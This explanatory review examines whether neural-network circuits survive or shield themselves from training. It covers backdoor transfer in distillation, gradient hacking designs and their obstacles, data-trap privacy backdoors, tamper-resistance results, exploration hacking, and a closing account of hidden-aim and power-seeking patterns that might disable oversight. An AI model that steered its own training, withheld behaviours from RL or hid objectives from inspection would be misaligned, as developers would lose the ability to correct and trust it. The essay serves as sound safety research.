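In distillation, a student model can learn from text sampled from a teacher model or from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods, using teachers that refused almost every request containing a trigger. Students trained on sampled text without the trigger refused 1.7 per cent of triggered requests on average, about the same as models with no such training (2.2 per cent). Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5 per cent on average, and 85.5 per cent in the highest case.

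The probabilities include answers the teacher rarely gives, so they may reveal a tendency to refuse that does not appear in sampled text. The rate was highest for a trigger made of words common in the transfer data, which fits the results on image classifiers.

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, found no such transfer, although their students also learned from the teacher's probabilities. They measured selectivity, the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average rate with six other strings of the same length. When no transfer prompt contained the trigger, the students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in all three model families. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered requests only with normal ones, so a student that had become more likely to refuse any request containing an odd string would appear to have the backdoor. Differences in models and training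 may also explain the disagreement.

Other traits can pass through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a student could acquire a teacher's preference for owls from sequences of numbers. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* how much this depends on the two models being alike. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of student runs gave the preferred animal a higher probability than any control run. Among those, the median gain over the controls was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and were pretrained on data in different orders, only 19 per cent of runs beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

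Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained in the Pythia models. The preference was therefore detectable in the transfer data as a statistical pattern that a human reader would probably miss.

Mansurov and colleagues found that knowledge of a school science test could also pass from teacher to student through number sequences. One student scored 56.3 per cent after learning from a teacher trained on such questions, compared with 47.4 per cent for one with an ordinary teacher. Most of their results come from a single run. The researchers suggest that such broad training changes a teacher's outputs on many inputs, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

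### Inherited or learned again

A student with the same backdoor as its teacher may have learned it from the training data rather than from the teacher. In their main experiments, Sumit and colleagues put the trigger in 150 of 3,000 transfer prompts. They also trained students without a teacher, using human answers to the normal prompts and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones. When the trigger always came at the end of the request, the Llama and Gemma students trained this way were almost as selective as the distilled ones (0.89 compared with 0.91 for Llama, and 0.77 compared with 0.81 for Gemma). Only the Qwen student, the smallest, needed the teacher, scoring 0.01 without it and 0.51 with it.

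The Gemma teachers also refused 44 to 89 per cent of requests with the trigger in the middle, although they had learned it only at the end of requests. Their distilled students refused 10 to 14 per cent of these requests, so the range of trigger positions that activated the students' backdoor came from the transfer data, not the teacher. The teacher mattered more when the trigger appeared at random positions, where Gemma students reached a selectivity of 0.54 with a teacher and 0.10 without one. A behaviour can therefore recur from one model to the next mainly because each model learns it from the data, with little or nothing passing from the old circuit to the new one.

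## Whether a subnetwork can protect itself from training

In the experiments described so far, circuits survived because updates happened to miss them or because the training data kept them useful. There is no convincing evidence that ordinary training has produced a self-preserving subnetwork, one whose computation helps it survive updates, so most of the debate is about whether someone could build one by hand and what further training would do to it.

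### The idea of gradient hacking

The idea of gradient hacking first appeared in 2019, in a footnote to the paper on learned optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues. *Gradient hacking* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) then discussed it more fully. Hubinger used the term for a model that hides an objective of its own from its developers and deliberately acts so that gradient descent changes it in a particular way. In his main example, the developers have the resources to inspect the model's reasoning for deception only once, at the end of training. A model that knew this might steer its updates towards a version that would still misbehave after release but no longer reasoned about deceiving anyone. Hubinger's remedy is to inspect the model throughout training.

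The model in this scenario cannot edit its weights. It can influence updates only through its computation, which affects how the loss responds to each weight. The footnote suggests that a model could check whether its objective has changed and fail badly if it has. Hubinger argues that gradient descent will not change the objective if moving any one of the weights that encode it would trigger this failure.

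### An attempt to build an example

Leo Gao's *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021) summarises a long discussion among members of EleutherAI, an open research group, who tried to design a gradient hacker by hand. Their design has these parts:

- an honest subnetwork, h, which does the task the developers set
- two functions, f and g, which turn each training input into a problem and a target answer for a second task
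- a malicious subnetwork, m, which attempts the second task
- a second loss, which measures how far m's answer is from the target
- an enforcement mechanism, which spoils h's output by an amount that depends on the second loss

If the network classifies scientific papers, for example, f could extract the body of each paper and g could extract its abstract, so m would learn to write summaries. The labels "honest" and "malicious" only indicate which objective a part serves. The aim is that training can reduce the damage to h's output only by making m better at the second task.

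A simplified version shows what goes wrong. Let the network's output be h + s(g − m)², where s is the strength of the enforcement, and suppose h is already correct and stays fixed. Start with m = 0, g = 1 and s = 1. Gradient descent on the squared error raises m, but it also lowers g and s. With small steps, m and g meet at 0.5 and s falls to 0.87, so half of the improvement on the second task comes from lowering g, which makes the task easier. If s starts at 0.25, training removes the enforcement completely by the time m reaches 0.07.

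The functions f and g, the second loss and the enforcement mechanism must therefore all resist updates. Otherwise the second objective drifts towards something trivial, or the enforcement disappears and nothing supports m. But the gradient has to pass through the second loss and the enforcement mechanism to reach m, so a simple barrier that protected these two parts would also stop the gradient from reaching m.

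The group found no working example, largely because of this conflict. Their best idea was to use operations built into the architecture that have no weights to update. An attention layer compares "queries" with "keys" and uses the match to set how much of each "value" it passes on. If m supplied the query, g the key and h the value, a poor answer from m would weaken h's output. This would require an architecture that scales queries and keys to the same length, and many architectures don't.

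Gao (2021) later concluded in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* that the difficulty was fundamental. In ordinary supervised training, the loss for every possible setting of the weights is fixed in advance. A subnetwork can change how the loss depends on the other weights, but training also changes the subnetwork's own weights, which tend to drift toward making the objective it enforces easier to satisfy.

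### Blocking the gradient

The gradient can reach m without passing through f or g, so a barrier could in principle protect them. The simplest barrier multiplies a part's output by zero, but then the part has no effect. A staircase function is more useful because its output shows which step the input is on, while its slope is zero on every step. *Obstacles* expresses doubt that training could easily learn such a function or would keep it stable. Other possible barriers are rounding errors that turn tiny gradients into zero and, in RL, the choice of discrete tokens that the model then reads back as input. Saturated units already block gradients in a similar way.

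Even a perfect barrier to gradients protects only the weights behind it. The connections that carry the subnetwork's output to the rest of the network still receive a gradient. If the output raises the loss, training can shrink those connections to zero, leaving the subnetwork intact but disconnected.

In a related experiment, one commenter on Hubinger's post trained a network to misread one handwritten digit as another, such as a 3 as an 8, while keeping the gradients on both digits at zero. They hoped that later training on correct labels would have almost no gradient with which to fix the mistake. That training fixed it anyway, although the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this.

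### Making useful computation depend on the part

Another proposal is to make h rely on f and g, so that changing f or g would harm the main task and later updates would reverse the change. *Obstacles* objects that h might work better with a different f or g, in which case training would change them to suit h. f and g would be stable only if they were already the best arrangement for the main task. They would then persist because they are useful, as the string-closing circuit does.

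Hubinger's check is meant to make the loss depend on the objective where the task does not require it. Suppose the weight v encodes the objective and equals 1, the main task pushes v down, and the check adds a large fixed penalty if v falls below 0.9. Until v reaches 0.9, the penalty contributes nothing to the gradient. Training therefore pushes v below 0.9, the loss jumps, and the gradient then acts on the weights that produce the penalty.

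A gradual penalty works better. Suppose the penalty is k(v − 1)² with k = 100, and the main task pushes v down with a slope of 1. Then v settles at 0.995, very close to its original value of 1. The remaining penalty still raises the loss slightly, so training lowers k, but the slope for k is only 0.000025, and plain gradient descent would take an extremely long time to remove the penalty. Adam takes nearly full-sized steps even with a slope this small. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would bring k to zero in about 100,000 updates, and weight decay with λ = 0.1 would meanwhile halve k about every 6,900 updates. A gradual penalty could thus preserve an objective for a while, but the usual optimizer would gradually remove the penalty.

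### Redundancy

A commenter on *Obstacles* proposed protecting a mechanism by including two different versions of it, each sufficient on its own. Changing one weight in either version would not affect the output, so every weight in both should have a gradient close to zero.

A reply in the same discussion gives a short proof against one form of this idea. Let two copies produce the outputs a and b, and let a smooth function C combine them. If agreement is to protect both copies, the slopes of C for a and for b must be zero wherever a = b. Now let the copies change together, so that a = b = x. Then

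dC(x, x)/dx = ∂C/∂a + ∂C/∂b = 0

A smooth function whose slope is zero everywhere is constant, so C gives the same output whatever value the copies agree on. The copies therefore cannot pass any information to the rest of the network while they agree.

The commenter answered that C may still vary where the copies disagree. The function (a − b)², for example, has no effect and no slope while the copies match, but it could act as a penalty if training changed only one of them. But training updates all the weights at once, and exact duplicates receive the same gradient, so they can change together without triggering the penalty.

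The proof also assumes that the slopes are zero at every value on which the copies agree, but a mechanism might need protection at only one value. For example, C = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) is a smooth version of logical OR, where a and b are the copies' outputs. When a and b are both 1, C is 1 and both slopes are zero, so the copies could spoil the network's output without receiving any gradient.

This protection is unstable. If something lowers both a and b to 0.99, each slope becomes 0.01, and training against C pushes both values down further. If we treat a and b as directly adjustable and use a learning rate of 0.01, their distance from 1 grows by 1 per cent per update, and both reach zero after about 460 updates. Weight decay alone could cause the initial drop.

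### The cost of idle machinery

Weight decay is a more general problem for these designs. A check that never fires or a spare copy that never makes a difference receives no gradient to offset the decay, so it fades with a half-life of tens of thousands of updates at typical pretraining rates. A subnetwork could cancel the decay under plain gradient descent if the loss fell by λθ²/2 for each of its weights θ. Every weight would then have to contribute to the task in a precise way, so the subnetwork would no longer be idle.

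A protective mechanism could avoid this disadvantage by using components that also serve useful tasks, as some backdoors do, but training on those tasks could then alter the mechanism.

### Why gradient descent is hard to manipulate

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (Beren Millidge, Conjecture, 2023) makes the strongest general case against gradient hacking. Millidge, who had also tried and failed to build small examples by hand, argues that a gradient hacker probably could not form or last long under ideal gradient descent. The gradient has a component for every weight that affects the loss, so if one part of the network, H, causes another part, X, to give wrong answers, the same update can weaken H itself, the signals entering H, the connection from H to X, and X's response to H.

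Ideal gradient descent also depends only on the slope of the loss at the current weights. A subnetwork is not protected because it reduced the loss earlier, and a sharp rise in loss a few steps away does not affect the next update. Millidge contrasts this with genetic algorithms, which keep a whole set of changes if the overall result improves, so a harmful part can survive because it arrived with a useful one.

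Real training is less ideal, because Adam's running averages make each update depend on past gradients, and Peng and colleagues found that curvature can dominate an update's effect. Millidge himself lists four possible weaknesses: limits on gradient size, averaging over batches, regions where the loss curvature slows training, and operations without a usable gradient. For example, a subnetwork with enormous weights might be safe if developers cap the size of each update. But under AdamW with weight decay coefficient λ, gradient steps can sustain a weight only up to a size of roughly 1/λ, or 10 at the usual setting, and decay shrinks anything larger. Millidge thinks the hardest case to detect would be a subnetwork that raised the loss on some examples in a batch and lowered it on others, so that the gradients on its own weights cancelled.

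There is also an argument about what happens when training converges. Suppose a part is so well protected that any small change that worsens its objective also worsens the main task. Let M be the loss on the part's objective and N the training loss. A small step along ∇M raises M, so it must raise N too. This means that

∇N · ∇M > 0 wherever ∇M is not zero

When training converges, ∇N is zero, so the dot product is zero, and protection this strong requires ∇M to be zero as well. M must therefore also be at a minimum or another stationary point. Near those weights, the part's objective no longer conflicts with the task.

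The two objectives could still conflict on inputs outside the training data. Gao imagines a network that reads handwritten digits perfectly but also checks each image for the factors of a particular huge number, and does something harmful if it finds them. This network has the same training loss as a harmless one. The harmful part survives because it is dormant, like a backdoor, and needs no special protection. Gao also notes that developers often stop training large models before they converge, so a part might only need to last until training stops.

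In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (2022), Richard Ngo thinks temporary influence is more plausible than permanent protection. If a model chose to perform badly in order to change certain weights, the gradient would also act against the weights that produced that choice. But the weights used for general reasoning might be robust to such updates, so the intended change could happen first. Ngo doubts that a model could create a new local minimum to stay in, because he expects such minima to be rare when weights can change in so many directions.

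*Challenge: construct a Gradient Hacker* poses the question as a mathematical problem. The task is to construct a network that receives its own weights as input, computes its gradient internally, and returns its weights to chosen values after a small disturbance, even though better values exist. Commenters suggested adding a layer that computes the gradient but has no connection to the output. This design fails because training would never restore that layer's weights after a disturbance. If the layer is connected to the output, training would teach the network to output the correct answers directly, since it needs them to compute the gradient. A network with all its weights at zero receives no gradient, but it does not return to zero after a disturbance.

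### Weights that store an example and then stop changing

The strongest evidence that part of a network can shield itself from updates comes from privacy research. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that someone who publishes a pretrained model can hide units in it that capture examples from other people's fine-tuning data. Each of these units, called data traps, must keep its example intact through thousands of later updates.

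A trap is a ReLU unit with output

ReLU(w·x + b)

and weights that make it respond to very few inputs. Let x̂ be the first training example that activates it, and let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. The update is then

w ← w − ηδx̂ and b ← b − ηδ

This update adds a scaled copy of the example to the weights. On any later input x, the value inside the ReLU is lower by ηδ(x̂·x + 1). If inputs are never negative and δ is large and positive, that value falls below zero for every input. The unit is then dead, and its weights receive no further gradient.

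Feng and Tramèr connected the trap to the rest of the network through a very large weight to make δ large and positive. When the trap fires, it overwhelms the normal computation and the network outputs an essentially random class. With C classes, the answer is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, which is 90 per cent for ten classes and 99.9 per cent for a thousand. A wrong answer produces the gradient that shuts the trap, but if the answer is right, the gradient opens the trap further and later examples overwrite its contents.

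In a small image classifier with 64 traps, most of the recovered pictures were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Traps in transformers were more fragile, because training also shifted the weights that carried their signals, and a trap that failed to shut could ruin the model. Feng and Tramèr reported transformer results only for runs where the model stayed usable. In those runs they recovered recognisable pictures from an image model and nearly perfect sentences from BERT.

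A data trap meets the definition of a self-preserving subnetwork in a narrow sense, because its own activity causes the update that protects it. But the update protects it by making it inactive, so it can no longer affect any output. Feng and Tramèr also set its weights by hand. Training seems unlikely to build a trap gradually, because a half-finished trap would disrupt the model's answers without protecting itself.

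### How long trained resistance lasts

Other researchers deliberately train models to be tamper-resistant, meaning that their safeguards survive further training or direct changes to their internal signals. This matters most for models with public weights, which anyone can retrain. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) uses this research as evidence about gradient hacking. One method, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the safeguards survive them. Its developers have control over the data and the optimizer that a subnetwork lacks. If even they cannot find weights that resist supervised fine-tuning, it should be even harder for a model to do so.

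In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, five of which had added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most damaging one that left the model with at least nine-tenths of its score on a general test. They scored compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 1, and every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR, one of the defences, lowered the compliance score under the worst attack by 0.12, but the model with TAR scored only about 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version.

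Resistance depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack (at most 64 training steps and 2 per cent harmful data), and it then cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR brought the score below 0.82. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers usually defeat the best methods within several hundred steps.

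The attacker's learning rate explains some of this gap. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge that defences had suppressed in a Llama model. Against the TAR defence, a learning rate of 0.000001 raised accuracy on a four-choice test only from 29 to 31 per cent in 510 steps. Accuracy reached 61 per cent in about 126 steps at five times that rate, and 64 per cent in about 66 steps at ten times. A developer who tested only the lowest rate would have greatly overestimated the defence's resistance.

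Rosati and colleagues also studied a way to slow training without changing what a model computes. In the small network y = a·b·x, replacing a = 1 and b = 1 with a = 100 and b = 0.01 leaves every output the same. But the curvature of the squared loss along b grows 10,000-fold, so gradient descent needs a far smaller learning rate to stay stable. Their method, SpecDef, similarly enlarges some effects of selected layers and adds other layers to compensate. However, they prove that an attacker who knows enough about the change can restore fast training by making the model larger, which takes resources in proportion to its size. SpecDef also slows learning in general and would not selectively protect one part of a network.

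The most durable resistance came from leaving knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, and no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such prompts. The resistance is not an example of a circuit protecting itself, because the filtered models had no hidden mechanism for fine-tuning to revive.

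These results are evidence that resisting supervised fine-tuning is difficult, but they do not prove it impossible. Better methods may exist, and most defences are applied only after pretraining, whereas a self-protecting subnetwork might develop during it. Attackers also choose their data and settings to defeat a safeguard, while ordinary training does not target a particular circuit, so a subnetwork that fails these tests could still survive a typical fine-tuning run, as some backdoors do.

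### Protection through behaviour

The protections discussed so far are meant to alter the gradient that a given training example produces. In RL, a model also influences which examples it learns from, because it trains on its own outputs. RL cannot reward a good method that the model is capable of using but never uses. If a model gives a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is a 45 per cent chance that this kind of answer never appears in a stage of RL with 8,000 attempts, however highly it would have scored.

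Ngo calls the deliberate use of this effect "exploration hacking" and now uses "gradient hacking" only for attempts to steer gradient descent itself. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) found that language models specially trained to resist RL through their choice of outputs could do so in some settings.

A model can protect a behaviour from reinforcement learning by not producing it, because the reward depends on what the model outputs. This doesn't require weights that resist updates, and because it depends on the whole model's output, it is not evidence that one part can defend itself against the rest. It can also happen without any strategy, since a model that always answers in English receives no reward for its French. Training on the model's other outputs can still change the weights behind the avoided behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning removes the protection, because the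 developer chooses the examples and the model learns from them whether or not it would have produced them.

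## Whether surviving updates amounts to selection

Training might favour goal-pursuing parts of a network even if none of them can protect itself. If pursuing a goal is one of the things that makes a circuit last, such circuits could build up over a long run without any special defence. The argument has four premises:

1. Circuits differ in how well they survive updates.
2. The difference depends on what the circuits do.
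3. Some circuits survive because they pursue a goal.
4. The effect accumulates over training.

### Two definitions of selection

The behavioral selection model, an account of how training shapes an AI system's motivations, defines selection broadly. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI system that affects what the system does, and a circuit can be one. Training selects a pattern if the pattern gains influence on behaviour.

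One way to measure influence is to disable the circuit and calculate the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities without the circuit and with it. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives each 50 per cent when the circuit is disabled. If the intact model gives the right answer 60 per cent early in training and 90 per cent later, the circuit's influence on this choice has risen from 0.02 to 0.51 nats.

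A stricter definition also requires copying with variation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions: the members of a population differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring inherit them. Some critics add that offspring need only resemble their parents, not copy them exactly. Even so, a successful circuit would have to produce more circuits like itself, and an update normally leaves one circuit where there was one before. Fine-tuning Llama on arithmetic did add heads to its box-tracking circuit that do the same jobs as the old ones, but the experiment did not show that the new heads descended from the old.

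Whole models fit the stricter definition better than circuits do. Developers copy a model's weights, train the copies differently, test them and build on the best one. A circuit can spread this way by being part of a successful model, whether or not it contributed to the model's success.

Some philosophers of biology accept an intermediate case, in which things differ in how long they last but never reproduce. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) agree that this can count as natural selection, but only within a population. They compare two explanations of why every child in a class is good at music: each child had years of lessons, or the school admitted only children who passed a music exam. The lessons explain how each child changed. The exam explains why the class contains these children and not others, and Hermida and Okasha count only this kind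 of explanation as Darwinian.

During training, the gradient improves each circuit, and weight decay removes circuits that are not used on the training data. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that without replication and new variation, selection may only sort what was there at the start, so the total variation can only fall. *From episodes to populations* argues that differences in lifetime are enough for selection to do more if random assembly keeps supplying new variants. In a network, the updates supply new variants, but these are far from random, so most of the improvement in a circuit comes from the updates and not from sorting.

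Mathematics gives some support to the broad definition. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from an equation that biologists use to describe changes in the average value of a trait:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the trait's value in each variant and w is the variant's relative growth. The covariance measures how far the faster-growing variants have higher values of the trait, and the last term covers changes within variants. Frank rewrites this as

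Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where f is a force that improves performance, M rescales it, b covers effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. This form also describes a single set of weights. In plain gradient descent, f is −∇L and M simply multiplies it by the learning rate. So natural selection and gradient descent share a form that does not require a population. But Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, and the equation behind it holds for any change at all. It cannot show that a particular change deserves to be called selection.

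Both definitions require circuits to differ in ways that depend on what they do. Under the broad definition, a single update can select a circuit, and accumulation over many updates affects only the size of the effect. The stricter definition also requires copying. None of the four premises establishes copying, and training does not clearly copy circuits, so the argument could succeed only under the broad definition. Neither definition requires goals, which matter here only because the argument's conclusion is about goal-pursuing parts.

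### What makes one circuit outlast another

There is strong evidence that circuits differ in durability. Backdoors planted in the same model varied widely in how well they survived the same fine-tuning, and Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, observed similar differences among structures that training had not planted. They trained small networks on modular addition, which a network can solve by placing the numbers around a circle. In circle k, the number t is at

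(cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p))

where p is how many numbers there are. With 59 numbers there are 29 different circles, and random starting weights contain a faint trace of each. After training with strong weight decay, only three to five circles remained.

The stronger a circle's initial trace, the more often it survived (correlation 0.85). When the researchers made one trace much stronger than the rest before training, that circle almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. A classifier using initial strength and early growth identified the survivors with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If 5 of 29 circles survive, predicting that every circle will die is almost as accurate, at 83 per cent, so the classifier's score means more if the researchers tested it on similar numbers of surviving and dying circles.

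These results are weaker evidence about whether a circuit's function matters. The circles are mathematically equivalent ways of doing the same job, so the ones that survived did so mostly because they started ahead. A circle's early growth may reflect how well the rest of the network could use it, but it is also the first part of the later growth it is supposed to explain. The circles also depended on one another. The network could not do the task with only one circle left. Its loss was still high with two and close to zero with three.

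Weight decay provides better evidence that function matters, because it removes unused circuits while those that the gradient keeps reinforcing remain. But a circuit's survival also depends on other factors, such as the learning rate and which weights it shares with other circuits, so it may have survived for reasons other than its function.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait from the spread of a trait that merely accompanies it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts leave more offspring, both traits spread, but there is selection *for* pumping only, because the noise does not help the animals reproduce. An experimenter can check this by muffling the noise while the heart goes on pumping, or by stopping the pumping and leaving the noise.

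To test whether function explains a circuit's survival, researchers could change what the circuit contributes to the output while keeping the size of its weights and the inputs that activate it the same, then continue training both the original and the altered version. If only the useful version lasted, its function would explain its survival. The way updates work makes this result very likely for circuits that help with the training task, but the durability of other circuits may depend more on where their weights happen to be.

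### Whether pursuing a goal helps a circuit last

A durable circuit that pursues a goal supports the premise about goals only if the goal contributes to the circuit's survival, as pumping contributes to the heart's.

*Selection processes for subagents* makes the most detailed case that training could favour separate goal-directed parts. It proposes five conditions. One is a shortage of time, as when an animal must fight or flee, and another is demands that vary separately. The other three are:

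- **Simplicity.** Several small circuits, one for each goal, may be easier for training to find than one large circuit that serves them all.
- **Other agents in the data.** A network that has to predict groups of people may learn to simulate several agents with different preferences.
- **Internal criticism.** Parts that work against each other, such as one that proposes actions and one that looks for faults in them, may perform better than a single part.

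The argument from simplicity is about how many settings of the weights contain a given circuit. Suppose four small circuits each need particular values for 100 weights, and one large circuit that handles all four goals needs particular values for 1,000. The small circuits together fix only 400 weights, so more of the possible networks contain them than contain the large one. The essay infers that training is more likely to reach a network with the small circuits, but which network training reaches also depends on where it starts and which way the gradient points.

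The essay also suggests an experiment on the shortage of time, which should favour separate planning circuits only if their plans are hard to compute and share little computation. Researchers would reveal the deciding variable only to the network's last layer and check whether the earlier layers prepare a separate plan for each of its values. A commenter offers a simpler task, in which a network must find the median of two equal-sized samples combined. The task's parts can be made more or less separate by changing how much the samples overlap. If every number in one sample is smaller than every number in the other, the network needs only the largest of the low sample and the smallest of the high one. More overlap requires more comparisons between the samples. This would be a good test of whether a network divides its work, but a part that only finds a maximum is not pursuing a goal.

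The same objection applies to most of the five conditions, because they favour a division of labour more clearly than they favour circuits with goals. A network might prepare two plans without either planning circuit preferring any particular outcome after the task. It might also simulate people's preferences without acting on them, and the essay leaves open when a simulated agent would start to affect the network's own decisions.

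Another commenter argues that conflicting preferences do not require separate agents. No mind can consider every aspect of a possible future at once, so the same future may seem attractive when a person thinks about one aspect and unattractive when they think about another. The person could describe this conflict as a dispute between subagents even if a single mechanism produced both reactions.

It is also unclear where goal-directed circuits would come from. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* claims that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that networks with random weights already contain deceptive agents, though it lists this among its contentious claims. Ding and colleagues did find useful structure in random weights, but that structure was a circle, which is a simple shape. If each number's representation has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers,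 random values can almost always be projected to form a perfect circle. A circuit that represents an objective and chooses actions to achieve it would need many more weights to fit together.

A pattern can gain influence without being useful if it exploits the way a system assigns credit. A commenter on *Demons in Imperfect Search* gives the example of EURISKO, an early program that looked for useful rules of thumb. One of its rules inserted its own name as the creator of other successful rules, which led the program to use it more often. Gradient descent has no record of authorship that a circuit could falsify, so a circuit could get credit for another circuit's work only by changing how the loss responds to the weights. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo objects that a self-reinforcing loop is not yet an optimizer. Even a circuit that gained influence this way might therefore have no goal.

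There is better evidence for goals in patterns of reasoning that involve the whole model. *Physics of RL* reports that reward-seeking reasoning, in which a model thinks about how to get a high reward and acts on its conclusions, has arisen in real RL training without anyone intending it. If such reasoning leads to higher-scoring answers, RL makes it more common, and the goal helps explain why the pattern gained influence. But a pattern in what the whole model writes does not show that a separate part of the network has a goal, or that the pattern resists updates.

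### Whether the effect accumulates

*Physics of RL* provides a simple model of how a small advantage can add up over training. Let p be the probability that an answer uses reward-seeking reasoning, a the average reward when it does, and b the average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. The expected reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)b

If RL adjusts the log-odds of p, called z, the slope is

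dR/dz = p(1 − p)(a − b)

Reward-seeking therefore grows only while it scores better than the alternative, and it grows slowly while it is rare. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the slope is 0.003 when p is 1 per cent and 0.075, 25 times as steep, when p is 50 per cent. While reward-seeking is rare, the specific skills get almost all the practice. If b reaches a before reward-seeking becomes common, the growth stops.

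Training on many tasks can change the outcome. Reward-seeking improves faster as the number of tasks increases if what the model learns about reward on one task also helps on others, while each specific skill helps only on its own task. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks it needed to become common. The simulations use equations that the author chose, and no language model was trained to test them. A commenter adds that reward-seeking may depend on the specific skills to earn any reward. If it contributes nothing of its own, there is no reason to expect training to strengthen it.

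Accumulation also works against harmful circuits. *Fruit of Preterition* argues that random variation in evolution can hide small differences in fitness, so slightly harmful parts of an organism can persist. It says later posts will extend the idea to neural networks. Gradient descent is also noisy, because each batch is a sample of the data, but the noise hides a steady push only for a time. After T updates, a constant push of size μ adds up to Tμ, while independent noise of size σ typically adds up to about σ√T. If the push is one hundredth the size of the noise, its total matches the noise's total after about 10,000 updates and is about ten times larger after a million. A slightly harmful circuit may therefore survive a short fine-tuning run but not a long one.

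In practice the push does not stay constant. The data may change, another circuit may take over the function, or the gradient may shrink once the network fits its examples. The attention heads in Pythia that gained a function and then abruptly lost it show that an early advantage need not last. There is still a good case that a useful function accumulates, because training keeps rewarding it whichever components perform it. A goal would have to keep helping throughout training, and only the toy model of reward-seeking describes how that might happen.

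### Three imagined circuits

A small equation shows what the premises imply for particular circuits. Let a circuit add gc to the network's output f, where c is the circuit's signal on a given input and g is the strength of the connection that carries it. With plain gradient descent and weight decay, each update changes g by

Δg = −η E[(∂L/∂f) c] − ηλg

where E is the average over the training data. The first term strengthens the connection if the circuit's signal tends to lower the loss and weakens it if the signal tends to raise it. The second term is weight decay.

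When a circuit is dormant, c is zero on every training input and only decay acts on g. The circuit may persist for a long time, but training has not selected it under either definition, because it gained no influence and left no copies.

Suppose the string-closing circuit also makes the model slightly more likely to choose single quotation marks for new strings, in places where the training data contain both kinds equally often and the loss is almost the same either way. Training selects the circuit because it closes strings correctly. The preference for single marks can gain influence along with the circuit, but it is not selected for. Weight decay can remove the preference without harming the useful part if the preference depends on separate weights, but training will maintain it as a side effect if it depends on the weights that close strings.

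**A useful circuit with an aim of its own.** Suppose a circuit helps a coding agent plan its work and also aims to get a particular company's software into every project. If the aim makes the code worse on some training tasks, the gradient acts against it. Suppose the circuit should always output 1, but on a fraction q of the training inputs its aim lowers the output by h. The average squared loss is qh², and plain gradient descent without decay halves h after about

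0.35 / (ηq)

updates. At a learning rate of 0.01, that is 3,500 updates if the aim interferes on one input in 100, and 350,000 if it interferes on one in 10,000. If it never interferes in training, the gradient does not act on it at all.

This calculation assumes that training can reduce h without damaging the planning. If the aim and the planning share weights, the aim may last longer because the planning helps more than the aim hurts. Even then, training selects the circuit for its planning. It would select for the aim only if the aim improved the planning, for example because wanting something from the finished project led the agent to check its work more carefully. Researchers could test this by disabling the aim and measuring whether the agent still did as well on the training tasks.

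### Being spared and being favoured

The three circuits illustrate a problem for the argument. The gradient leaves a circuit unchanged if, like the idle passenger, it has no effect on the training loss, but training increases a circuit's influence only if the circuit lowers that loss. A circuit that pursued an aim at the expense of the task would raise the loss, so updates could change it and training would not increase its influence.

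A circuit can influence behaviour during training and survive without being selected for. In the digit task that Shenfeld and colleagues used, any even answer counted as correct, so a circuit could have moved probability from "4" to "8" without changing the reward. But increasing that circuit's influence would not raise the reward either, so any growth would have to come from chance or from sharing weights with something useful.

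A circuit can escape the dilemma by being useful on the training inputs and acting differently on others. It gains influence as other useful circuits do, and the behaviour that training would discourage never occurs during training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* gives this as the reason to ask what motivates an AI system as well as how it behaves. It describes three kinds of pattern that could produce the highest-scoring behaviour in training. One kind aims at reward, or at keeping its influence, for its own sake. Another seeks influence in order to pursue some later goal, and the third is a collection of narrower habits suited to the training tasks. After deployment, a pattern that seeks long-term power might try to disable oversight, while narrow habits would be unlikely to lead to competent plans to do so.

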